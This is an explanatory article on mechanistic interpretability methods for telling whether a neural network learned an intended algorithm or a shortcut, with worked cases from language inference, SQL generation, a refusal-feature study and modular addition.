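# Telling whether a neural network learned an algorithm or a shortcut: evidence from symbolic rules and circuit analysis

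## Why correct answers do not show which algorithm a network learned

A neural network's designers choose its structure and training examples, but they don't write the steps it follows. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. The trained network may carry out the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that its designers intended. It may instead rely on a shortcut, a different rule that also succeeds on the training data and on ordinary tests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to tell the two apart by examining the network's internals. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. In one approach, researchers first write symbolic rules, which are explicit conditions, in logic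 or code, on what a network must compute or depend on if it runs the intended algorithm. They then check whether the network's internals meet those conditions.

Suppose a network learns to add pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, and no training pair needs carrying, as in 23 + 45 or 61 + 18. School addition, with carrying, fits these examples, but so does a cruder rule that adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit of each result. The two procedures agree on all 3,025 of the 10,000 possible pairs that need no carrying. If a tester trained the network on 2,500 of those pairs and tested it on the other 525, either procedure would get a perfect score, so the score would not show which one the network had learned. Only the remaining 6,975 pairs distinguish the two procedures, because the column rule gets every one of them wrong. For 27 + 45, for example, school addition gives 72 and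 the column rule gives 62.

A harder test does not always show which procedure the network learned. Three-digit sums such as 512 + 346 are longer than any in training, but they need no carrying either, so both procedures give the correct answer.

### Shortcuts and the tests that miss them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used the term "shortcut" to bring together cases of a problem that machine learning had known by several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper arranges decision rules, which map inputs to outputs, in nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, and most of these fail even on the training data. Within it are the rules that solve the training data, some of which overfit and so fail on new examples of the same kind. A smaller set also solves these new examples, called in-distribution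 inputs because they are drawn like the training data, and most benchmarks contain only such inputs. This set contains both shortcuts and the intended solution. On out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data, the intended solution still works but the shortcuts fail.

Their demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. A simple three-layer network learned location. It did very well on held-out pictures from the original pool, where all three rules work, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no longer matched category.

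An out-of-distribution test does better, but it rules out only the shortcuts that fail on it. Varying the size of the stars and moons rules out pixel counting but not the location rule. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test should have a clear shift in the data and a well-defined correct answer, and should be hard for most current models. Tests soon stop meeting the last condition. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning that was meant to prevent shortcuts. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked more closely and found more shortcuts than the designers had foreseen.

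*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) formalizes this worry for tests that alter an input and check whether the output changes as it should. A single relation between a change in input and the expected change in output never identifies which inputs a system uses, and making that relation stricter cannot replace adding an independent one. The paper also derives, without running a model, the "blind score" that a policy would get on such a test if it read none of the input. Three vision–language models scored far below the blind score, and the tests could not distinguish any of them from the same model instructed to ignore the video. Without the blind score for comparison, these results would have been hard to interpret.

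### Right answers for wrong reasons in language

Some of the clearest early cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on both sentences, yet the classifier labelled 67 per cent of one large test set, SNLI, correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 34 per cent of the time. On a second set, MultiNLI, the classifier reached about 53 per cent, against 35 per cent for the most common label. It could exploit clues left by the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, who tended to produce contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never", and entailments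 by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with "animal".

That result concerns the data, and a network does not have to use every clue in its data. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test sets into easy examples, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 per cent on the hard part. The drop suggests that the model relied on the clues, though the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

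McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a specific shortcut. A system can correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The same rule wrongly judges that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported this word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it, but 133 of those 261 had a negation in the premise only, so a second shortcut could account for them. McCoy and colleagues built a test, HANS, around this rule and two narrower versions of it. A network that followed the rules would be right exactly when the answer was entailment. Four models came close to that pattern. They were almost always right when the answer was entailment and, in most cases, under 10 per cent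 right when it was not, where guessing would have given 50. But BERT, then a leading language model, scored 39 per cent on one type of non-entailment sentence, though it scored 0 per cent on simple swaps of subject and object.

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test, but they ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on the subject–object swaps. Runs with the same architecture and data and nearly the same test score could therefore have learned quite different rules, though even the best run was only modestly above chance on the swaps and had hardly mastered the grammar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*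 (2023) recounts a related finding by Juneja and colleagues, that the runs which generalised better and the runs which relied on word overlap lay in separate basins of the loss landscape (regions of low training error).

### Function, procedure and components

The column rule and school addition compute different functions that give the same answers on the training pairs. A network could also store a table of all 10,000 answers. It would then compute the same function as school addition on that range, but by a different procedure, so no test pair in the range could distinguish the two.

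The neuroscientist David Marr listed four levels at which to describe the nervous system in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), and settled on three in his 1982 book *Vision*. The University of Edinburgh's course page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates the three with a cash register. At the computational level, the register follows the theory of addition. At the algorithmic level, it adds the least significant digits first and carries. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors. For a neural network, the corresponding questions are which function it computes, by which procedure, and in which components. However, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

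Behavioural tests show which function a network computes, not which algorithm it uses. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an extreme case with two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have identical statistics two steps after the input. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the networks, however many trials are run, but a reading from one interior unit a step earlier can.

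Intermediate values can distinguish procedures that give the same answer. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, point out that a factorised expression and its expansion are equal but require different computations. Evaluating a(b + c) means adding and then multiplying, while evaluating ab + ac means multiplying twice and then adding. Only the first calculation produces b + c, so finding that a network represents and uses this value would favour the first procedure over the second.

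This kind of reasoning needs an intended algorithm that someone can write down. A sorting program must return the same items in order, and textbook procedures specify what exists at each stage. After three rounds of selection sort, for example, the three smallest items are in their final places. Parsing, which recovers the grammatical structure of a string, has similarly explicit procedures. Designers must still choose among procedures, since merge sort produces the same list through different stages. In open-ended writing, many different essays would answer the same request, and no reference procedure specifies what a writer should have computed halfway through. Ito and colleagues add that when a model is trained on internet text, it is difficult even to identify which problems it learned to solve, whereas algebra provides unlimited problems of known complexity. Their definition of algorithmic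 generalisation requires a model to agree with the target function, with probability above 1 − ε, on new combinations of elements and operations that all occurred in training. This is a demanding standard for the function a network computes, but the network can meet it with any procedure that produces the right outputs.

### Tools for looking inside a transformer

Many of the networks researchers examine this way are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Successive layers then update these vectors. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position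 into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

The heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector they read. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer L, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)],

where h(0) is the token's initial vector and each bracket holds what one layer adds. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part contributed to an answer.

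Researchers usually measure the answer by the logit difference, which is the score for the correct token minus the score for a chosen wrong one. For "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this one most (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). Components that raise all names equally do not affect it, and it shows partial effects that accuracy would miss.

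A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as whether a carry has occurred, from a network's activations, the values its parts produce as it runs. A flexible probe may be accurate because of its own learning, so Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from the accuracy on the real labels. A large gap is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but later layers may never use it.

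Ablation tests whether a network uses a component. The researcher removes the component's contribution, or replaces it with a constant, an average or a value from another input, and measures how the output changes. This can understate the component's contribution, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 logits would appear to contribute only 0.6.

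Activation patching is more selective. Take the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The researcher runs the network on the Colosseum prompt, the clean run, and stores its activations. Next comes a run on the Louvre prompt, the corrupted run, in which one stored activation, say the output of one MLP, overwrites its counterpart while everything else proceeds as usual. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information about the landmark, and later layers use it. The size of the move, as a fraction of the gap between the two runs, is

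recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

with each term a logit difference. Suppose the logits for Rome and Paris are 15 and 11 in the clean run, a difference of 4, and 10 and 12 in the corrupted run, a difference of −2. After the patch they are 13.5 and 11, a difference of 2.5. Recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. Accuracy would have recorded a complete success, since Rome now ranks first, and it would have recorded nothing at all for a patch that reached −0.5 and so closed a quarter of the gap.

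*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that the fraction can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A patch that only damages the network could also give 0.75, by leaving the logit for Rome at 10 and lowering the logit for Paris to 7.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately.

The direction of patching also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on the clean ones. If the answer requires two components together, restoring only one does not recover it, but corrupting only one breaks it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one leaves it intact. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompts that produced it, so patching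 on sums without carries would reveal little about how a network handles carries.

Large networks have too many connections to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates each effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with that activation. If an activation changes by 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every connection. The method assumes that the logit difference changes linearly with the activation, so its estimates can be inaccurate where the relationship is nonlinear.

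Researchers use such scores to look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. In small transformers, for example, one attention head copies each token's identity to the next position, and a second head uses those copies to continue a repeated sequence, so that the network predicts C after A B C A B. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's output when everything outside the circuit is replaced with other values. If the network produces a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone produces 3, the circuit retains 75 per cent. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. A faithfulness score depends on the replacement values, and it does not show what the circuit computes, since a circuit that implements a shortcut can also be perfectly faithful.

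### What each kind of evidence can settle

Suppose we want to know whether the addition network carries. Testing it on new inputs, such as 27 + 45, can rule out the column rule, but cannot distinguish carrying from a stored table that covers the same pairs. A probe that reads the carry from the activations shows that the information is present, but not whether anything downstream depends on it. Patching can establish that dependence. If copying a carry from one sum into another raises the next digit by one, the network uses the carry, at least on sums of that kind, though the rest of its procedure could still differ from school addition. The most demanding evidence is a match with the algorithm's intermediate steps, which researchers call causal abstraction. To test for it, they pair each step with a part of the network, swap activations between runs, and check that the output changes as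 it would in the algorithm. A match can show that those parts play the algorithm's roles on the inputs tested, provided the pairing is not so flexible that an untrained network would match as well.

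## Database queries: a hierarchy of three rules

A network that turns English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, has to use the exact table and column names listed in the database's schema. If a user asks for "earnings", the column may be called salary in one database and income in another. The intended algorithm looks the name up in the schema, while the shortcut guesses it from the question.

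Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr proposed symbolic-mechanistic evaluation in a 2026 position paper and describe it again in their later paper, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). The framework tests whether a model is accurate and whether its internal workings are consistent with an intended mechanism. For the position paper, they trained two identical networks of 33 million parameters to write SQL. One was trained with the schema and the other without it, so the second could only learn to guess.

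Besides shortcuts, Habibi and co-authors worried about leakage, or benchmark contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. A network can then recall the answers, so a high score on supposedly new questions shows little. They therefore proposed non-negotiable rules, which are symbolic rules that a network must meet however accurate it is. Their main example was the network trained without schemas, which got 94 per cent of field names (the names of columns) right on unseen data.

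### Why guessing works so well

The task comes from *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), a synthetic data set made for interpretability research. Each example has a question, a statement that defines the table, and the correct query. In one, the user asks for "recent message", "date of birth", "url" and several other items from "refinement options". The table is called search_filters, and its columns include last_message, birthday and website. Leaving out the other items, the correct query is

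SELECT last_message, birthday, website FROM search_filters.

That example comes from a version of the data with synonyms. In the basic version, the question already contains the exact names, so a network can find them without the schema. Harrasse and colleagues changed a name in the question or in the schema and checked whether their own 33-million-parameter network still performed well. It relied on the schema for table names but on the question for field names, so it had not learned to look up fields in the schema, even though every training example included one.

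The synonym version makes guessing only a little harder. It replaces 80 per cent of table names but only 50 per cent of column names, so half the columns still appear in the question exactly as they do in the schema. Table names come from a list of just 200 and column names from a list of 300, and the training and test examples share the same vocabulary and patterns. A network that has learned to translate "date of birth" as birthday can therefore use that translation in a test query it has never seen.

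This makes 94 per cent a less surprising score for a network that guesses. The network's weakness is clearer under exact match, a stricter measure that requires the whole query to be correct. The network trained with schemas scored 94.0 per cent on this measure, and the one trained without them scored 72.1 per cent. A small error rate on individual names would produce a gap of about this size. TinySQL tables have between 2 and 12 columns, and a query selects anywhere from one column to all of them, or four on average if both numbers are drawn uniformly. If a network gets each name right 94 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 0.94⁴ = 78 per cent of the time. A few mistakes in table names would account for the rest of the gap.

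So accuracy counted by field name did not reveal the failure, but other measures of accuracy could. Another behavioural check is to withhold the schema. A network that looks names up would then have to guess and should do worse, while if the network never used the schema, its accuracy would not change.

### The three rules

The rules compare two prompts that differ only in one schema token. For example, a table called employees has the columns salary and city, and the question is "Show me the earnings from employees". In the clean prompt, x, the schema contains salary. The corrupted prompt, x′, has income in its place. D is the logit difference, here the score for salary minus the score for income.

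The first rule, R1, requires sensitivity to the schema token. With τ for a threshold, it can be written as

R1: |D(x) − D(x′)| > τ.

R2 requires that patching a single layer recover the clean behaviour. With r(x, ℓ) for the recovery when the tester copies the clean activation at layer ℓ into the corrupted run, the rule is

R2: R1 holds, and r(x, ℓ) ≥ ρ for some layer ℓ,

where ρ is a second threshold. R3 adds that the layer must be the same across examples. Under R2 each example may pass through a different layer, so a network could satisfy it with a patchwork of unrelated mechanisms. R3 is meant to exclude that, on the reasoning that an algorithm should do the same job in the same place each time.

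Suppose a network reads the schema (the numbers here are invented). On the clean prompt, D is 5 and the network answers salary. On the corrupted prompt, D is −3 and it answers income. The shift of 8 passes R1 if the threshold is 1. Patching the schema token's position between the first and second layers raises D to 3, so recovery is (3 + 3) / 8 = 0.75. If ρ is 0.5, the example passes R2. If the same layer also gives high recovery for the other examples, the network passes R3.

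Suppose a network has memorised "earnings means salary" and doesn't use the schema. It answers salary on both prompts, which is wrong on the second because the table no longer has a salary column. Changing a word in a prompt usually moves a network's scores a little, up or down. Suppose D rises from 6 on the clean prompt to 7.5 on the corrupted one. The network has become more confident of salary even though that column is gone. R1 takes the absolute value of the change, so it records a shift of 1.5 and the network passes.

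| | Reads the schema | Guesses from the question |
|---|---|---|
| D on the clean prompt | 5 | 6 |
| D on the corrupted prompt | −3 | 7.5 |
| Size of the shift (R1) | 8 | 1.5 |
| Recovery when the patch precedes the first layer (R2) | 1 | 1 |
| Answer on the corrupted prompt | income | salary |

The memorising network would fail a stricter first rule that required D to be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one, so that the answer has to follow the schema. It would also help to replace city with region as a control. If this moves the scores as much as replacing salary does, the network is reacting to a change in the text and not to the column it needs.

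### What a pass is worth

Across all categories, the network trained with schemas passed 76 per cent of the time and the network trained without them 59 per cent, a difference in the predicted direction. But 59 per cent is high for a network that had no opportunity to learn the intended algorithm. It is the closest thing the experiment has to a score for a network that uses a shortcut, so the 76 per cent has to be compared with it, just as a score on an input-change test has to be compared with the blind score.

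A single pass is weak evidence of which of the two networks is being tested. If the network is chosen by a coin toss and passes on one example, the chance that it is the one trained with schemas rises from 50 per cent to 76 / (76 + 59), or 56 per cent. A failure is slightly more informative and lowers the chance to 37 per cent. Evidence accumulates over many examples, but only because the tester already knows how often each kind of network passes. If a third network of unknown training passed 68 per cent of the time, the tester could not tell which of the two it resembled.

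Each category had just 20 examples, so one example changes a pass rate by 5 percentage points. For two networks with pass rates near these, the standard error of the difference within a category is about 14 points, so a gap of 17 could easily be chance. The overall comparison is more reliable, because with a hundred examples per network the standard error would be about 6.5 points and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 17. Varying the thresholds can show whether the order of the two networks depends on a particular cutoff, but it can't explain why the weaker one passes so often. The paper's effect sizes don't resolve this either, since those in the text differ from those in its results table.

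The internal test also separates the networks less sharply than exact match did. The network trained without schemas failed more than four times as often as the one trained with them on exact match (27.9 per cent against 6.0), but less than twice as often on the rules (41 per cent against 24). Both measures rank the same network first. The weaker separation would be acceptable if the rules had found something exact match could not, such as a network with perfect answers and the wrong mechanism.

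The better network's failures are also hard to interpret. It wrote 94 per cent of queries perfectly but broke the rules on 24 per cent of the examples tested. If the two sets of examples are comparable, it often gave the right answer while violating a condition that is supposed to be necessary. It may guess some names, as the TinySQL network did, or the rules may miss lookups that it performs in some other way, for instance across two layers that a tester would have to patch at the same time. The pass rates fit either explanation. The networks' labels don't settle the question, because they describe how each network was trained, and Harrasse and colleagues' result shows that a network trained with a schema does not necessarily use it.

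### Where the patch goes

R2 and R3 look like stronger tests than R1 because they involve the network's internals. How much they add depends on exactly where the tester inserts the clean activation, and the tester can work this out from how a transformer computes, without running an experiment.

The two prompts differ in one token. Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains only that position's token and its place in the sequence. Copying the clean value into the schema token's position there turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean prompt, so the rest of the computation is identical to the clean run and recovery is exactly 1. This would also happen in an untrained network or one that memorised every answer. It is the only reason the guessing network has a recovery of 1 in the table above.

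Some standard tools patch the residual stream at the start of a layer, before the layer's attention and MLP have added anything. *Attribution Patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses this convention. Patching "layer 0" then restores the input, so every example that passes R1 also passes R2. These examples pass R3 as well, because layer 0 works for all of them, so the three rules are equivalent.

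If the tester replaces the residual stream at every position, not just at the schema token, recovery is 1 at every layer, because later layers receive no other input. Patching only the schema token's position after the first layer doesn't guarantee recovery, because later positions may already have copied information from the corrupted token, and the patch doesn't change what they hold. The most demanding option is to patch only what one layer adds to the stream and leave the corrupted token in place. High recovery would then show that the layer's contribution carries the column name to the answer.

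The choice also affects how to read the finding that layers 0 to 2 dominate. When the patch covers only the schema token's position, recovery tends to start high and fall in later layers, because attention has by then copied the information to later tokens. Early layers would therefore dominate in almost any network that used the token at all, including one that merely reacted to it. Harrasse and colleagues' 33-million-parameter network has only two layers, numbered 0 and 1. Its residual stream can be patched in three places (before, between and after the layers), so if "0 to 2" numbered those places, the finding would cover the whole network. The same finding would be more informative in a deeper network.

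Harrasse and colleagues studied a larger network, with 24 layers, and looked at the position where it is about to write the next token instead of at the schema token. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into next-token scores as though that layer were the last. SQL keywords such as SELECT became likely in earlier layers, and table names only in deeper ones. This result differs from the patching result but is compatible with it, because patching shows up to which layer the schema token's position still matters, while the logit lens shows at which layer the answer becomes likely where the network is about to write.

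Even a well-placed patch may not identify the layer that does the lookup. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron in the following layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's value from the clean run is enough to recover the answer, because that value already includes the head's effect. R2 would therefore attribute the whole computation to the neuron's layer, even though the head did part of it.

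### What consistency across examples adds

R3 is based on the reasonable idea that a network running an algorithm will use the same components each time. But a network can also use the same components each time without running an algorithm, and there is direct evidence of this from larger language models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest attribution scores. They counted a component as part of the task's circuit if it was in this top 10% for at least half the examples.

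With one of Li and Subramani's two attribution methods, the median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6 per cent, which would count as strong consistency under a test like R3. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With the second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The same components recurred because the models used them for nearly everything. A layer is coarser than a head or an MLP block, so finding the same layer in every example is weaker evidence than the consistency they measured.

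Finer circuits, built from individual MLP neurons, had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, so these circuits were specific. But the median overlap between an example's circuit and the task's circuit fell to 3.9 per cent. With so little overlap, a rule requiring the same parts in every example would fail nearly every network, whatever algorithm it ran.

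Harrasse and colleagues found similar variation in TinySQL itself. Their activation patching results differed across four prompts, even though in each one the table had three columns and the user asked only for the first. Given this variation, if a single layer passes for every example, the first thing to check is whether the placement of the patch guarantees that result.

A more useful version of R3 would therefore compare tasks, testing whether the layer that restores the column name also restores something unrelated to the schema, such as the sort direction. TinySQL makes this easy because its harder queries include a sort direction that depends only on the question. A layer that restores both equally well is probably just an early layer. If a layer restores the column name but not the sort direction, there is some reason to think it takes part in the lookup.

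### Learning the rules from the network

Writing rules in advance makes it possible to find that a network doesn't follow them. But someone has to know the right rule, which is straightforward for a schema lookup and much harder for most of what language models do. Two papers from 2026 instead derive the symbolic description from the network.

The first is the follow-up by Habibi and colleagues. They wanted to describe when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, refuses a request. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features drawn from a large set, and kept 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. A linear formula then predicted the model's tendency to refuse from those features, with one weight for each. If X holds the feature values for every prompt and Y the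 log-probability of a refusal, the weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where λ keeps the weights from growing too large. The result is symbolic in the sense that a person can read it, since each weight belongs to a labelled feature such as requests to stereotype a group.

The formula was not very accurate. It correctly classified 69.6 per cent of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 68.0 per cent. It beat the baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, scoring 63.9 per cent against 50.0. Habibi and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide to which features push towards refusal, not as the model's full decision rule, and say it captures what the model currently does, not what it should do. A formula fitted this way can't serve as a non-negotiable rule. If they had fitted one to the SQL network that guesses,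 it would have described the guessing, and the network's outputs would have matched it.

The second paper, *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* by Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), starts from circuits. They argue that researchers have no common formal language for saying what a circuit computes, or when two circuits are evidence for the same mechanism. They describe each circuit in two ways. The causal functional signature records what the components do, based on their causal effects and the roles of the tokens involved. The architectural signature is a set of logical rules about how the circuit is put together.

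They learn the second description by inductive logic programming. *AGEL-Comp* (2026) defines this method as finding a hypothesis, written as a logic program, that generalises a set of examples given background knowledge. Here the examples are circuits, and the background knowledge consists of structural facts about them, expressed so that they don't depend on the size of the model. An invented example of a rule is "a circuit is of the copying type if it has an attention head in the last third of the layers that reads from a head in the first third". A person can check such a rule against a new circuit whether the model has 12 layers or 48.

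Aljaafari and colleagues also compare logical rules with one another, using θ-subsumption, a standard test of whether one rule is more general than another. Rule C subsumes rule D if the variables in C can be replaced with terms from D so that every condition in C is also a condition in D. For example, "some head feeds some MLP" subsumes "an early head feeds a late MLP", because anything that fits the second rule also fits the first. Two research groups that found circuits in different models could use the test to decide whether their descriptions are compatible.

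The functional signatures showed different strategies for different types of task. In some tasks, attention heads copied information, and in others, MLPs bound pieces of information together. The learned rules separated circuits by structure substantially better than two standard methods, one that compares circuits as graphs and one that reduces each circuit to a list of numbers. The rules also transferred to models of other sizes and architectures.

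The rules depend on the circuits they are learned from. Li and Subramani found that their two attribution methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by an average of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A learned signature could therefore reflect the discovery method as much as the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that structural differences between circuits are not sufficient evidence that their mechanisms differ.

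Aljaafari and colleagues report a contrast between types of task, but telling an algorithm from a shortcut requires a contrast within one task. In the SQL case, a network that looks up a column copies its name from the schema, whereas the network that Harrasse and colleagues found using a shortcut copied the name from the question. Attention heads could do the copying in both, and the two circuits might have the same structure. The functional signature might still distinguish them, since it records the roles of tokens, but only if it assigns different roles to words in the question and words in the schema. To learn a rule that identifies the shortcut, the method would need examples of both circuits, labelled by someone who already knew which was which.

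## Modular addition and group multiplication: one task, several algorithms

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. When the modulus is small, researchers can test a network on every input. Many networks get every answer right, so evidence of how they compute the answers has to come from their internals or the details of their output scores.

### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

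Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. A modulus of 7 shows how this works. The circle has seven points, 51.4 degrees apart, and with w = 2π/7 the number a sits at (cos wa, sin wa). The number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). Two trigonometric identities combine them:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

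sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The result is (0.62, 0.78), the point for 1, which is correct because 3 + 5 equals 1 modulo 7. The network then gives each candidate c the score cos w(a + b − c). The correct answer scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, and the other candidates score below zero.

With a modulus of 113 the points are much closer together, and the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles, replacing w with a multiple kw, and adds the scores. In the example, a second circle with k = 2 increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' network used five values of k, called key frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

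Several findings supported this account. A sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from the logits, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

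They then used the key frequencies to build two progress measures, which track how far a network has moved towards its final algorithm. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the circular method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. A memorised table is spread over all the frequencies, and removing the key ones leaves most of it intact, so excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorisation.

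| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network relies less and less on its memorised answers, but training and test loss hardly change. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removes the memorised answers. Before then, a tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the network had only memorised the training pairs. A poor test score therefore does not show that the intended kind of algorithm is absent.

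Barez and colleagues describe a related account by Varma and others, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. The account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. The progress measures are less useful for prediction. Nanda and colleagues could measure earlier stages only after analysing the finished network to find the key frequencies, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

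### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method Clock and found that similar networks can use a different one. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention, which gives every position the same weight.

The difference matters because Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Ordinary attention can do this because its weights depend on the input, but fixed attention can only add or average. The fixed-attention network used a procedure that Zhong and colleagues called Pizza, which also starts with two points on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them.

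Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all give 1. Their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre of the circle, some on one side and some on the other. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from the ReLU units in an MLP (a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). In a simplified version, a midpoint (x, y) becomes

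α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2.

This roughly doubles the midpoint's angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Doubling the angle makes both halves of a line point in the same direction. For 3 + 5, the midpoint (−0.56, −0.27) becomes (0.29, 0.38), at an angle of 53 degrees. The nearest of the seven points is 1, at 51 degrees. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this step in real networks.

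Clock and Pizza both pick the right answer, but they score the candidates differently. Clock gives candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). Pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its score also depends on the difference between the two inputs.

| Score for the correct answer, 1 | 4 + 4 | 0 + 1 | 3 + 5 | 2 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

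The Pizza algorithm is weakest when the inputs are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With ordinary attention, accuracy on a single circle did not depend on the difference.

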